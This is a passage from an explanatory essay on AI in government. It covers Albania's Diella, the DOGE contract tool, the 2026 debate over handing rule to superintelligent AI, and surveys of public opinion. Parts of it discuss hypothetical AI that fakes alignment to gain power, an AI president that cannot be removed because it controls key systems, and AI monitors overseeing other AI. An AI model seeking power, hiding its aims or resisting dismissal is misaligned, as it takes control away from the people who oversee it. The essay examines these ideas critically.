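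The Albanian and American cases are not fair grounds for rejecting Sætra's argument, because neither government met its conditions. The American case does raise a difficulty, though. Sætra needs a workable boundary between fundamental goals, which people choose, and policy, which the AI forms. Voters could all have agreed on the goal of good care for veterans and less waste, but the important choice was in the phrase about contracts several steps removed from care, which looked like a technical detail. A citizen who voted only on fundamental goals would never have seen it. The machine would have to bring such choices back to people, and somebody would have to decide which ones were important enough.

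### Who answers for a mistake

Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Albania, somebody is at least legally in charge. Parliament can question Rama about Diella, and voters can remove him. Diella has no money and no legal existence, so suing it would be pointless. When the actress Anila Bisha alleged that the virtual minister used her face and voice without permission, she took the government to court, and the government denied misusing her likeness.

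It was harder to identify who was responsible in Washington. In February 2025 a White House official told a court that Musk, whom almost everyone took to be the head of DOGE, had no formal authority to make government decisions. The White House later named Amy Gleason, a health-technology executive, as acting administrator. That November the head of the government's personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation, eight months before its mandate was to end. The agencies that had signed the cancellations remained legally responsible for them, but members of Congress could no longer summon anyone who ran DOGE.

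A person who wants the software overruled needs a decision to appeal and reasons to dispute. An American agency that repeals a regulation must normally publish the proposal, consider comments and explain itself, and a court can cancel the repeal if the explanation is arbitrary. An agency could not satisfy a judge just by saying that a program had recommended the repeal. Contractors have less protection, because the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience and pay some of the contractor's costs. A firm that lost work because of a false price might therefore recover money but not the contract, and the patients or researchers who relied on its work would have no claim. In Albania, losing bidders can appeal, and if the prosecutors are right about the kidnapping, somebody considered those appeals a threat. An appeal against Diella's scoring would be much less useful if the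 bidder could not see how the program had reached the score.

Officials can switch off software that errs, but this punishes nobody and may leave the same people free to write the next version. DOGE did dismiss Lavingia after 55 days, shortly after he gave a magazine an interview about his work. The dismissal was not over the $34 million contracts, which ProPublica had yet to report.

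## The 2026 debate about handing government to superintelligent AI

The people who installed Diella and the Veterans Affairs tool could switch them off. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many people in the AI industry read, considered giving power to AI that people might never be able to switch off. His essay "Against Against Handover" defends handoverism against critics who reject the idea outright. Handoverism means putting aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues the goals or values its makers intend) in control for people's own good. By the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had publicly rejected handing society over to AI.

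### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Banks

People who worry about AI had been discussing benevolent machine rulers for more than twenty years. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, asked what goal a superintelligence should have. He did not trust programmers, himself included, to write one down for all of humanity, because they would leave something out, as Wiener's factory owner did. His proposal, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, was that the AI work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish to be.

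In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He wants the diamond more than box A, so an AI that extrapolates his wishes gives him box B. The word "coherent" refers to the next step, in which the AI combines everyone's corrected wishes. It acts where those wishes largely agree and holds back where they conflict.

The man with the boxes can check the result by opening them, but a devout woman has no way to check an AI's conclusion that she would give up her religion if she knew more. If the AI arranged society accordingly, her objections would count only as evidence of what she does not yet know. Saint-Simon had the same trouble with people who did not recognise that his direction for society was just. Yudkowsky saw the danger. He wanted humanity to stay in charge of its own destiny, treated the procedure as a way to start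 rather than a permanent government, and suggested that somebody should be able to inspect the outcome beforehand and veto it. He has since urged governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a "singleton" as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could end wars and arms races, because no country could break its agreements and go unpunished. But if its aims were bad, nobody would be able to correct it. A singleton might control only the most dangerous weapons and leave everything else to local governments.

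The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote the most attractive version of rule by machines. In his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, machines called Minds run enormous ships and artificial worlds, and the people who live on them lack nothing. People still vote on some large questions. When the Culture goes to war in *Consider Phlebas*, those who object split off and form their own society. But the Minds are so much more capable that the people depend on their good nature, and Banks, like Asimov, could make his machines kind by writing them that way. Technologists read the novels. Elon Musk liked them, and his rocket company SpaceX named landing platforms after ships in them, but this doesn't show that he favors rule by machines.

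### The state as a service

Alexander separates handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the cost of human interests. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives examples of successionism. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis describes humans as "an intermediary step" and a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Musk became interested in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page, but he has recently used the same image, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Either view could lead people to put an AI in charge, but if they then learned that it was going to let humanity die out, a handoverist would want to stop it and a successionist might not.

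Alexander also treats the state as a provider of services, which AI may automate as it does other services. A resident of Lyon wants clean water, safe streets and a court that settles disputes within a year, and may not care whether a civil servant or a machine arranges them. On this view, handing government to AI continues the automation that tax offices began decades ago.

The comparison works well for water but less well for courts and police, which can take away a person's money or freedom. A customer who dislikes one telephone company can switch to another, but a resident who dislikes the police has to change the government, which is possible only if elections survive the automation. Elections might also matter less. Governments have had to listen to people partly because they needed people's taxes, work and military service. A state that ran on AI would need none of these, so people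 would rely on its goodwill even if they still voted.

### Five kinds of handover

Alexander describes five versions of handover. Going by what the first four names usually mean in politics, and by his own words about the fifth, they would divide power roughly like this:

| Version | What the AI would decide | Could people take power back? |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Whether a human government has crossed a fixed line, and what to do about it | They would keep everyday government but could not overrule the guardian |
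| President Claude | Whatever a president decides, within the limits of the office | Yes, if elections and impeachment still worked |
| Parliament of Angels | Laws and budgets, which many AIs would debate | Only if people chose the members or could dissolve the assembly |
| Night Watchman | How to prevent violence, probably including the construction of rival AIs | Probably not, though they would decide most other things |
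| God | Everything, including what society should aim for | Only if the AI chose to return it |

The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time it returned power to civilians within a few years and left them a new constitution. An AI in this position might do nothing for decades. But it would decide for itself when someone's actions justified intervening, and the Turkish precedent suggests that if it were strong enough to suspend the rules, it could also rewrite them.

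President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, looks like the mildest of the other four, since presidents are limited by terms and legislatures, but those limits would be hard to enforce on an AI. If voters dismissed it after four years, and by then it ran the army's communications, the government's payroll and the court records, its successor could take office only with its cooperation. For this reason, Henrik Skaug Sætra's defence of government by AI included a requirement that people have a backup, which means keeping enough trained people and separate systems to govern without the AI. That is expensive, and it would look wasteful for as long as the AI did well.

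A parliament of AIs would have some protection against error, because one member could notice another's mistake. That protection depends on how much the members differ. A hundred copies of one model would have the same blind spots, so their combined vote would be little more reliable than one copy's. Models from different companies may also share faults if they learned from much the same text.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, draws the five versions along a control slider from human rule to God. The order makes more sense if the slider measures how hard each arrangement is to undo rather than how many decisions the AI makes, because a night watchman, an old nickname for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud, decides far less than a parliament does. An AI that people could disarm could not stop a determined group from building a dangerous rival, so a useful night watchman has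 to be permanent. It would be a singleton with few duties. Handover therefore has at least two dimensions, how much the AI decides and whether people can change their minds. A person could reasonably accept a president with broad powers for four years but refuse a permanent watchman with narrow powers.

Parekh, a writer on the technology business, rejects the slider altogether. He prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two AIs in charge. This would spread power more widely, but it doesn't address the reason Bostrom's readers took singletons seriously, which is that some of those billions of AIs would work for people who want a war.

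### "Arrange the world as you see fit"

Teslo thinks Alexander favours the fifth version. In the passage she quotes, he writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction" and humanity's. He suggests prompting it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

The implied reasoning is that we gain nothing by giving instructions to an AI that shares our values and is much wiser than we are. Telling it to do what it would have done anyway is unnecessary, and telling it to do something else means asking for something worse by our own standards.

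The alternative, an AI that obeys every order, may also be worse than it sounds. If that AI is powerful enough to run the world, whoever gives the orders runs the world. A kind AI that refuses to obey a dictator is safer than an obedient one, and this is probably the best argument for handover. But it does not favour God over the milder versions, because President Claude could also refuse an illegal order.

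The argument depends on the AI actually being aligned, but people could go only by whether they were satisfied that it was. An AI that wanted power and was clever enough to govern the world would presumably pass their tests too. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent. In practice, a few hundred researchers and executives would make that judgment, and everyone else would live with the result.

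This version also goes further than any real plan from the Technate to Diella, because the machine would set the goals as well. In all of those plans, people would still set them, whether the hundred directors of the Continental Control, the Soviet or Chinese Communist Party, or Edi Rama. Its design therefore fails Sætra's first condition, that people keep control of society's direction.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou objects to something that even a perfectly aligned AI could not fix. He counts Alexander among his role models as a writer, but lists Alexander's prompt alongside smaller things that gave him the same feeling. One was a talk he had looked forward to, where the slides were full of text Claude had written. Another involved a friend who had never speedrun *Pokémon Blue*. The friend used Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the game and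 had a world record after a couple of days.

The friend got the record without learning much about the game. That's fine if only the record matters, but most people who chase records also want to have earned them. People may likewise want to have worked out for themselves how to live together, and an AI could give them excellent laws without giving them that. Alexander's supporters could answer that a truly aligned AI would take this into account and leave people plenty to do. But an AI that steps back so that people can feel in charge, while ready to step in if they go wrong, has not given them what Zhou misses.

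### A ten-year delay

Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a race to build superintelligence ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 a group that included most of his co-authors published *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for avoiding both outcomes. Teslo found few concrete accounts of handover and calls *AI 2040* the most concrete.

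Superintelligence arrives in the proposal too, but in 2040 instead of 2030, because the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side can destroy the other's newest computers if the agreement breaks down, an arrangement modelled on nuclear deterrence. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project stresses that this is a recommendation and not a prediction, and subtitles it "The least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's view is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

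The delay has advantages for anyone considering handover. Researchers would have ten more years to learn how to tell an aligned AI from one that only looks aligned. Open research would let outsiders check the results. No single company could decide for everybody, because dozens would be at the same level. The public would also have time to argue about which of Alexander's versions, if any, it could accept.

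But mainly governments would have the power to reverse course, because they could destroy each other's chips. Citizens would need a different power to dismiss an AI that both governments liked. And a delay gives people time to consent, but it doesn't require anyone to ask whether they do.

### Teslo's objection from consent

The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo published her essay on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She wrote that even the optimistic visions of life after superintelligence leave people well cared for in a civilisation they no longer control. She could not see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity was supposed to agree to such a future. She also worried that people who no longer needed each other's work would have little left to offer one another.

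Teslo's question about consent is harder to answer when the handover is permanent. Voters could approve President Claude for four years and then refuse to renew the appointment, but a vote for God would be the last one that counted, and it would bind people not yet born. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person cannot use freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up what justified letting him choose. A majority that votes away all future votes does something similar, except that it gives up the minority's freedom as well as its own.

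Handoverists reply that every generation binds later ones, by writing constitutions, using up oil or starting wars, and that a generation that kept control and then lost a war against a hostile AI would have bound its descendants more completely than any handover could. This shows that the unborn have an interest in the outcome, which nobody denies, but not that the eight billion people now alive have agreed to a handover.

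Teslo also says that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth. Personal computers and the internet were supposed to give individuals more power, but the makers of superintelligence expect it to leave individuals with less. She told *The New York Times* that some of the people building it want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this alongside a more comfortable view from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". Roon wrote that embracing the machine future has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades, so organisations give more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals.

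### Ball's silent consensus

On 22 October, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a silent consensus in the AI industry. He said the industry has largely accepted that AI will surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of governments and companies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Industry insiders do not think this is good. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said.

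Ball told the audience that he despised the consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". As evidence against the consensus, he argued that a believer who had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago would have predicted much more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about how fast people expected change, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because the consensus concerns AI that is better than people at nearly everything, which employers cannot yet use.

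Ball admitted that he might be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people, he said, many of liberalism's basic principles might "have to go out the window". Competition could push companies to hand decisions to AI even if nobody in them wants AI to run the economy. Suppose one shipping firm lets an AI set prices and routes within seconds, while its competitor waits for a manager's approval. If the AI's decisions are usually good, the competitor loses customers until it stops waiting. Governments that compete with each other, especially over weapons, face the same pressure.

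Ball (2026) published *The Silent Consensus*, an adapted version of the lecture, on OpenAI's website on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own. A silent consensus is hard to document. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, denied being part of it, and Ball worked for Anthropic's main competitor. But Teslo, who had no company to defend, reached a similar conclusion from her own conversations.

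### Preferring, expecting and settling for AI rule

Teslo's essay opens with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying, which he feared most.

He expected AI rule and ranked it above extinction, but he did not prefer it to the alternatives he would have liked to have. The term "handoverism" obscures these distinctions. Parekh defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should," hand over control, which covers both a forecast and a wish. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should do so. He is a handoverist by Parekh's definition, but whether he is one by Williams's depends on what he would do if he thought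 he had a choice.

A person can even choose handover while disliking it. Suppose a woman values a future of human self-government at 100 points, life under a kind AI at 60 and extinction at 0. She thinks trying to keep people in charge of superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of success, and handing over to a carefully aligned AI has a 50 per cent chance. For simplicity, every failure means extinction.

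- Keeping people in charge is worth 100 × 0.2 = 20 points.
- Handing over is worth 60 × 0.5 = 30 points.

So she supports handover, although she thinks self-government is far better. Now suppose somebody persuades her that governments have a 40 per cent chance of preventing superintelligence, which would also preserve self-government. That option is worth 100 × 0.4 = 40 points, so she changes sides without changing her values. The man in San Francisco described superintelligence as something "we cannot stop at this point", which amounts to setting that chance at zero.

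Much of the debate therefore concerns probabilities rather than ideals. Alexander's remark about the godlike AI expresses a preference, since he would choose that future if he were sure the AI was aligned. Ball's colleagues, as he describes them, are making a forecast. Musk has made both kinds of remark. His comparison of future humans to "pet Labradors" is a prediction, while calling the bootloader's outcome a great success comes close to approval. Counting the forecasts as preferences would overstate how many technologists want AI to rule.

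### What Anthropic believes

On 25 November Madison Mills of Axios, citing anonymous sources, reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. She wrote that executives at rival companies were objecting, and that critics thought this would gradually lead to the loss of free will.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. According to *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Amodei argued that even if an autocrat governed more efficiently, that would not justify giving up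 self-government, and wrote that this argument applies word for word to government by AI. Axios stood by its report.

The report and the denial can both be true, because Amodei denied holding a much stronger view than the one Mills described. She said that view was common among Anthropic's staff, and connected it to Amodei's outlook. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the Axios framing uncharitable because everybody who uses AI gives it some decision-making power, as he was doing with the coding program he had running at the time. He also confirmed that the denial matched what Amodei had consistently said in public.

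*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) cites an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zhou dates the slide to 2023. Mowshowitz doubts that the company's leaders fully approved it, and the words were not Amodei's. The slide is good evidence that somebody at Anthropic once found the idea attractive, but poor evidence of company policy three years later. The phrase is also confused, because a god kept in a box is under someone else's control and would not usually be the one ruling.

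Connor Williams thinks the denial is not credible. He argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He adds that the public strongly dislikes the idea, but that it is mainstream among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has been influential at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) also notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

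Critics most often cite Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Zhou reads it as describing a future in which AI does everything essential and looks after people like a loving parent. In one economic arrangement Amodei considers, AI systems run the economy and give people resources according to what the AIs think it makes sense to reward. This would transfer a great deal of power to AI, but he offers it as one guess among several about how people might live without jobs, and he has argued at length that democratic institutions should govern AI. Williams's inference shows only that Amodei can imagine such a future, not that he would choose it over one in which people governed.

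Amodei's own answer was to separate governing from doing tasks. He argued that driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program from start to finish does not mean ruling anybody, and that automating such work could save lives. The distinction is clear for the cancer drug but much less clear for office work in a government, where a technical setting can hide a political choice, as it did in the Veterans Affairs tool. If AI does enough of a state's tasks from start to finish, it will make many such choices, whether or not anyone has handed over the government.

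Amodei wrote that society may need to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Anthropic had said earlier in November that it would not be safe to let Claude build the next generation of leading models without real human oversight and understanding. Yet according to The Straits Times, the company also says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September. The limit would then depend on how well the remaining people understand what they approve. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, has warned about AI companies handing work over to AI in this way and wants them to report to the government how much of their research they have automated.

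### The companies as rivals

The executives who argued for human control in November also sell AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference. Mowshowitz interprets the Axios report's references to "top AI executives" as largely meaning OpenAI's side of the story. He also quotes another observer who took some of Altman's recent comments as thinly veiled criticism of Amodei.

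The timing gave both Anthropic and its rivals a commercial motive for their positions. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before, and Mills wrote that many people saw it as the company in the lead. Rivals that could not claim a better model could present themselves as being on humanity's side instead. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while selling products that automated tasks, just as his did. He was defending a newly listed company, so his argument is open to the same suspicion.

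None of this makes the statements false. Castro observes that the executives' positions are closer together than their rhetoric. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in charge, and all three lead the development of systems that would make that harder. Garrison Lovely criticizes this development, arguing that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines meant to replace people, because nobody voted for the project and nobody would if given the chance. If he is right, the companies already lack legitimacy, even before any handover of government. But inventors have rarely asked for a vote, and voters did not approve the electronic computer. Lovely must therefore also claim that superintelligence would change people's lives too much for the usual practice to apply, and the companies' own descriptions of it support that claim.

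### Whether anyone has another plan

Mowshowitz opposes handover but thinks the critics have not offered an alternative. In his view, every other plan he knows of, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or would soon fail. He thinks the companies know that people do not want handover, but that the companies have no better plan and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work something out.

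The most detailed alternative he discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Well-behaved systems would stay ahead of badly behaved ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. The monitors need checking too, which people could do if the gap between them and the monitors grew slowly enough. Barak accepts that on the present course the gap will grow too fast, and that people would quickly lose control. His plan therefore needs a cap on the speed of progress, which he does not know a good way to set or enforce. This supports Mowshowitz's charge of instability, since a company that ignored the cap would pull ahead.

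On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement titled "People must remain in control of the future". The news site The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

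They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 8. A limit would forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because requiring a company to prove something before it proceeds is a limit, even if the threshold moves later. But much depends on who judges the proof, since companies have a strong incentive to accept their own proof quickly and to resist accepting each other's.

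A limit on AI's intelligence would also leave open how much authority to give the AI that companies could still build. Nobody thinks Diella is superintelligent, but Rama promised it control of Albania's public purchasing.

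## What surveys show about technologists and the public

Nobody has measured whether technologists favour rule by machines more than other people do. Researchers have surveyed technology founders about politics, AI researchers about the future, and the public about giving politicians' jobs to algorithms, but no published survey, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have asked technologists and the public the same question about whether machines should govern. The best-known estimate, that 30 to 40 per cent of one group of technologists would accept AI rule, comes from conversations, not a survey.

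### Founders and billionaires

In 2017 David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of American technology companies. They asked about ordinary policy questions, such as whether the government should provide universal health care even if that meant higher taxes, and compared the answers with those of campaign donors and the general public. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019) reports that the founders were liberal on redistribution, social issues and trade, but conservative on the regulation of business. Most rejected the libertarian idea that government should provide defence and police and otherwise leave people alone.

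The survey included no questions about rule by machines, or even about rule by experts. Someone who wants higher taxes to pay for hospitals could want a parliament, a board of economists or a computer to set those taxes. The survey is evidence against the common picture of technology founders as people who want hardly any government, which fits Nick Szabo and the early blockchain enthusiasts much better. But many founders are not engineers, and most engineers never start a company, so the survey provides little evidence about the people who write the code.

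Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey studied an even smaller group in *A class for itself?* (2021). They started from *Forbes* magazine's list of the 100 richest people in technology and analysed what these people had published, because they were unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. Thirty had usable verified Twitter accounts, which supplied 49,790 tweets. The researchers compared these with the same number of tweets from a random sample of American users, and also examined the mission statements of the billionaires' charities. The researchers' software mostly counted words and ignored their order.

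The billionaires appeared more meritocratic than other users, or more inclined to think that talent and effort should determine who gets ahead. Their views on democracy were inconsistent. Unlike ordinary users, they tended to deny a connection between democracy and money.

Nobody asked the billionaires about rule by machines either. A belief in merit could lead someone to support technocracy, but most people who want jobs to go to the best candidates also want to vote. Tweets are also weak evidence of what billionaires believe, since an assistant may have written them and few people would announce on Twitter that they were tired of elections.

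### What AI researchers have answered

Surveys of AI researchers are larger, but most of their questions are about what will happen. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent.

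That wording treats permanent disempowerment as a disaster comparable to extinction. A researcher who expects a kind AI to take over permanently, and people to be happy under it, has no obvious way to answer, because it is unclear whether a comfortable life without political power counts as severe disempowerment. Two researchers who expect the same future could give answers of 1 and 90 per cent.

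The survey also shows that specialists are as sensitive to wording as anyone else. Some of the researchers got a narrower question, which counted only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was higher, at 10 per cent, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it. The extra words presumably made them think of a particular scenario.

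The Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the public many of the same questions, which allows a more direct comparison. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American experts in the second half of 2024, finding the experts through the programmes of AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, against 17 per cent of the public.

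The groups hardly differed, however, on control. Fifty-seven per cent of the specialists and 55 per cent of the public wanted more say over how AI was used in their own lives. Only about one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections. This is some evidence against the idea that people who are enthusiastic about AI also want to be governed by it. The evidence is limited because Pew asked about the AI of 2024 and about influence over one's own life, and a person might want to keep that influence while letting a machine manage public finances.

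### Teslo's estimate

Ruxandra Teslo's estimate does concern AI rule. Parekh reports that she thinks 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the laboratories. She based this estimate on what people told her during her first three weeks in San Francisco.

She was well placed to learn that serious people hold this view, since employees may tell a dinner guest what they would never write in a company survey. But she could not learn the percentage this way. Suppose she had talked to forty people and fifteen of them (37.5 per cent) sounded like handoverists. Even if those forty had been a random sample, the true share could easily have been anywhere between 23 and 52 per cent. The people she met were not a random sample. People who like to discuss the end of human government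 are probably easier to meet at parties than people who go home after work, and people tend to introduce acquaintances who think as they do. The AI safety community also has no membership list, so it isn't clear whom the percentage describes.

Parekh says she counted people who are resigned to AI rule together with people who would welcome it. The share who want machines to rule must therefore be smaller than the share she reported, but how much smaller is unknown.

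Within a month, Williams cited the estimate without these qualifications, giving it as 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community, not just of people outside the laboratories, and writing that they support handover. Williams may therefore be counting as supporters people who told Teslo that they dreaded AI rule but saw no way around it.

Jasmine Sun, a writer who also lives in San Francisco, has gathered opinions in a similar way for longer. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that interviewed her for its podcast, describes her as going to the parties, seeking out every faction and asking people what makes them tick. The summary of the episode, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), quotes her account of a man who worried less about what would happen to humans than about humans staying in charge: "what if the monkeys are still running the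 show?" He thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans did.

Sun did not think this was the majority belief. That is consistent with Teslo's account, because the man's view was closer to successionism, which Teslo also found to be uncommon. Together, the two accounts suggest that the more extreme view is rare and the milder one fairly common, but both writers relied on the people they happened to meet.

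Public statements can at least be checked, and Teslo's essay links to a collection of them about the good future, made by co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind and by Elon Musk. Two questions recur in the collection: whether the speaker cites Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and whether he accepts that people might end up as well-kept pets. Parekh used the collection and his own reading to place sixteen people and the *AI 2040* team on a map, which runs from those resigned to a handover to those who expect billions of AIs to work for people. He puts Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who expect a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. According to the collection, Musk was expressing a fear when he made his remark about pet Labradors in 2015, but he had accepted the prospect by 2026.

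Founders' remarks to interviewers are better documented than party conversation, but they have the same gap as the study of billionaires' tweets. Interviewers asked these men different questions, and a few dozen of their remarks can't show what thousands of employees think.

### Public support for experts and algorithms

Pollsters have asked the general public much more directly. For *Globally, Broad Support for Representative and Direct Democracy*, the Pew Research Center (2017) asked people in 38 countries about a system in which experts, not elected officials, decide what is best for the country. It repeated the question in 24 countries in 2023. IE University in Madrid asked Europeans about government by AI in its *European Tech Insights* surveys of 2019 and 2021. In the most recent poll on the subject, the firm Blue Rose Research asked Americans about the futures that AI companies describe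 as success. Teslo (2026) reports the results in *Building an unpopular world*.

| Pollster | Date and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 2017, 38 countries | Experts decide instead of elected officials | 49% called it good in the median country |
| Pew | 2023, 24 countries | The same | 58% called it good in the median country |
| IE University | January 2019, about 2,500 Europeans | An AI makes important decisions about running the country | 25% in favour |
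| IE University | January 2021, 2,769 people in 11 countries | Parliament has fewer members, and an AI gets their seats | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Blue Rose Research, in Teslo | 2026, just over 2,000 US adults | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% against |

Rule by experts clearly appeals to many people besides engineers. In 2017, about half the people in a typical country told Pew that it would be a good way to govern. But 78 per cent in the median country said the same of representative democracy, so many of them must have approved of both. They may have wanted politicians to listen to experts more, but Pew's question didn't include that option. Support for rule by experts was higher in a later survey, at 58 per cent, but the two surveys covered different sets of countries, so the rise may not reflect a change of mind.

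Much of the apparent doubling in support for government by AI between IE University's 2019 and 2021 surveys may come from a change in the question. In 2019 the question was about AI making important decisions about the country, possibly alone, while in 2021 it was about giving AI some seats in a parliament where human members could still outvote it. The 2021 proposal also meant fewer politicians, which many people would like regardless of AI. Someone who wanted a third fewer members of parliament might have said yes without thinking much about who replaced them.

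Support in 2021 varied widely by country. It was 66 per cent in Spain, 59 per cent in Italy and 56 per cent in Estonia, while 69 per cent of the British, 56 per cent of the Dutch and 54 per cent of Germans were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60 per cent of Americans were against. If the sample was divided evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about six points. The German result is therefore compatible with an even split, but the gap between Britain and Spain is far too large to be due to chance.

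Oddly, the Dutch, the Germans and the British had been more open than other Europeans to AI as the 2019 question described it. Perhaps they trust their parliaments more and dislike shrinking them. Or perhaps few people in any country had a settled opinion on a proposal they had never heard.

More than 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the 2021 proposal, as did 56 per cent of those around 40, but most people over 55 did not.

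### Experiments on advice and decisions

An experiment can isolate the effect of the machine's role by describing different roles to similar groups, which polls from different years and countries can't do. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) ran such an experiment in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*. They showed each of 572 people one of three arrangements for making EU decisions: politicians alone, an AI system alone, or both together. Participants then rated how much citizens could take part, how good the procedure was and how good the results would be.

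Respondents thought that decisions by politicians alone left citizens the most room to take part. They rated the procedure and results about as highly when politicians and AI decided together as when politicians decided alone. They tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate. So people did not object much to a machine as long as elected politicians were involved. In the terms of Henrik Skaug Sætra's defence of government by AI, they cared about keeping control.

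*In AI we trust?* (Theo Araujo, Natali Helberger and colleagues, 2020) seems to point the other way. The survey asked a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands about automated decisions in the media, health care and the courts. People worried about the risks of such decisions in general and had mixed opinions on whether they were fair or useful, but when asked about a specific decision, they often rated the AI as highly as a human expert, or higher.

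These results can be reconciled because the studies compared AI with different decision-makers. Araujo and colleagues compared it with unelected experts, so replacing them took no votes away from anyone. Starke and Lünich compared it with politicians. People may accept a machine as a better official but still reject it as a ruler, which is again the distinction between competence and legitimacy. Support also varies with the stakes. In IE University's 2024 survey, 79 per cent of Europeans supported AI in public services such as traffic management, but 64 per cent opposed letting it decide on parole.

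All these participants were rating a one-paragraph description. None had lost a benefit because of the system or waited a year for an appeal, and experience with it could change their opinions in either direction.

### Polling on superintelligent rulers

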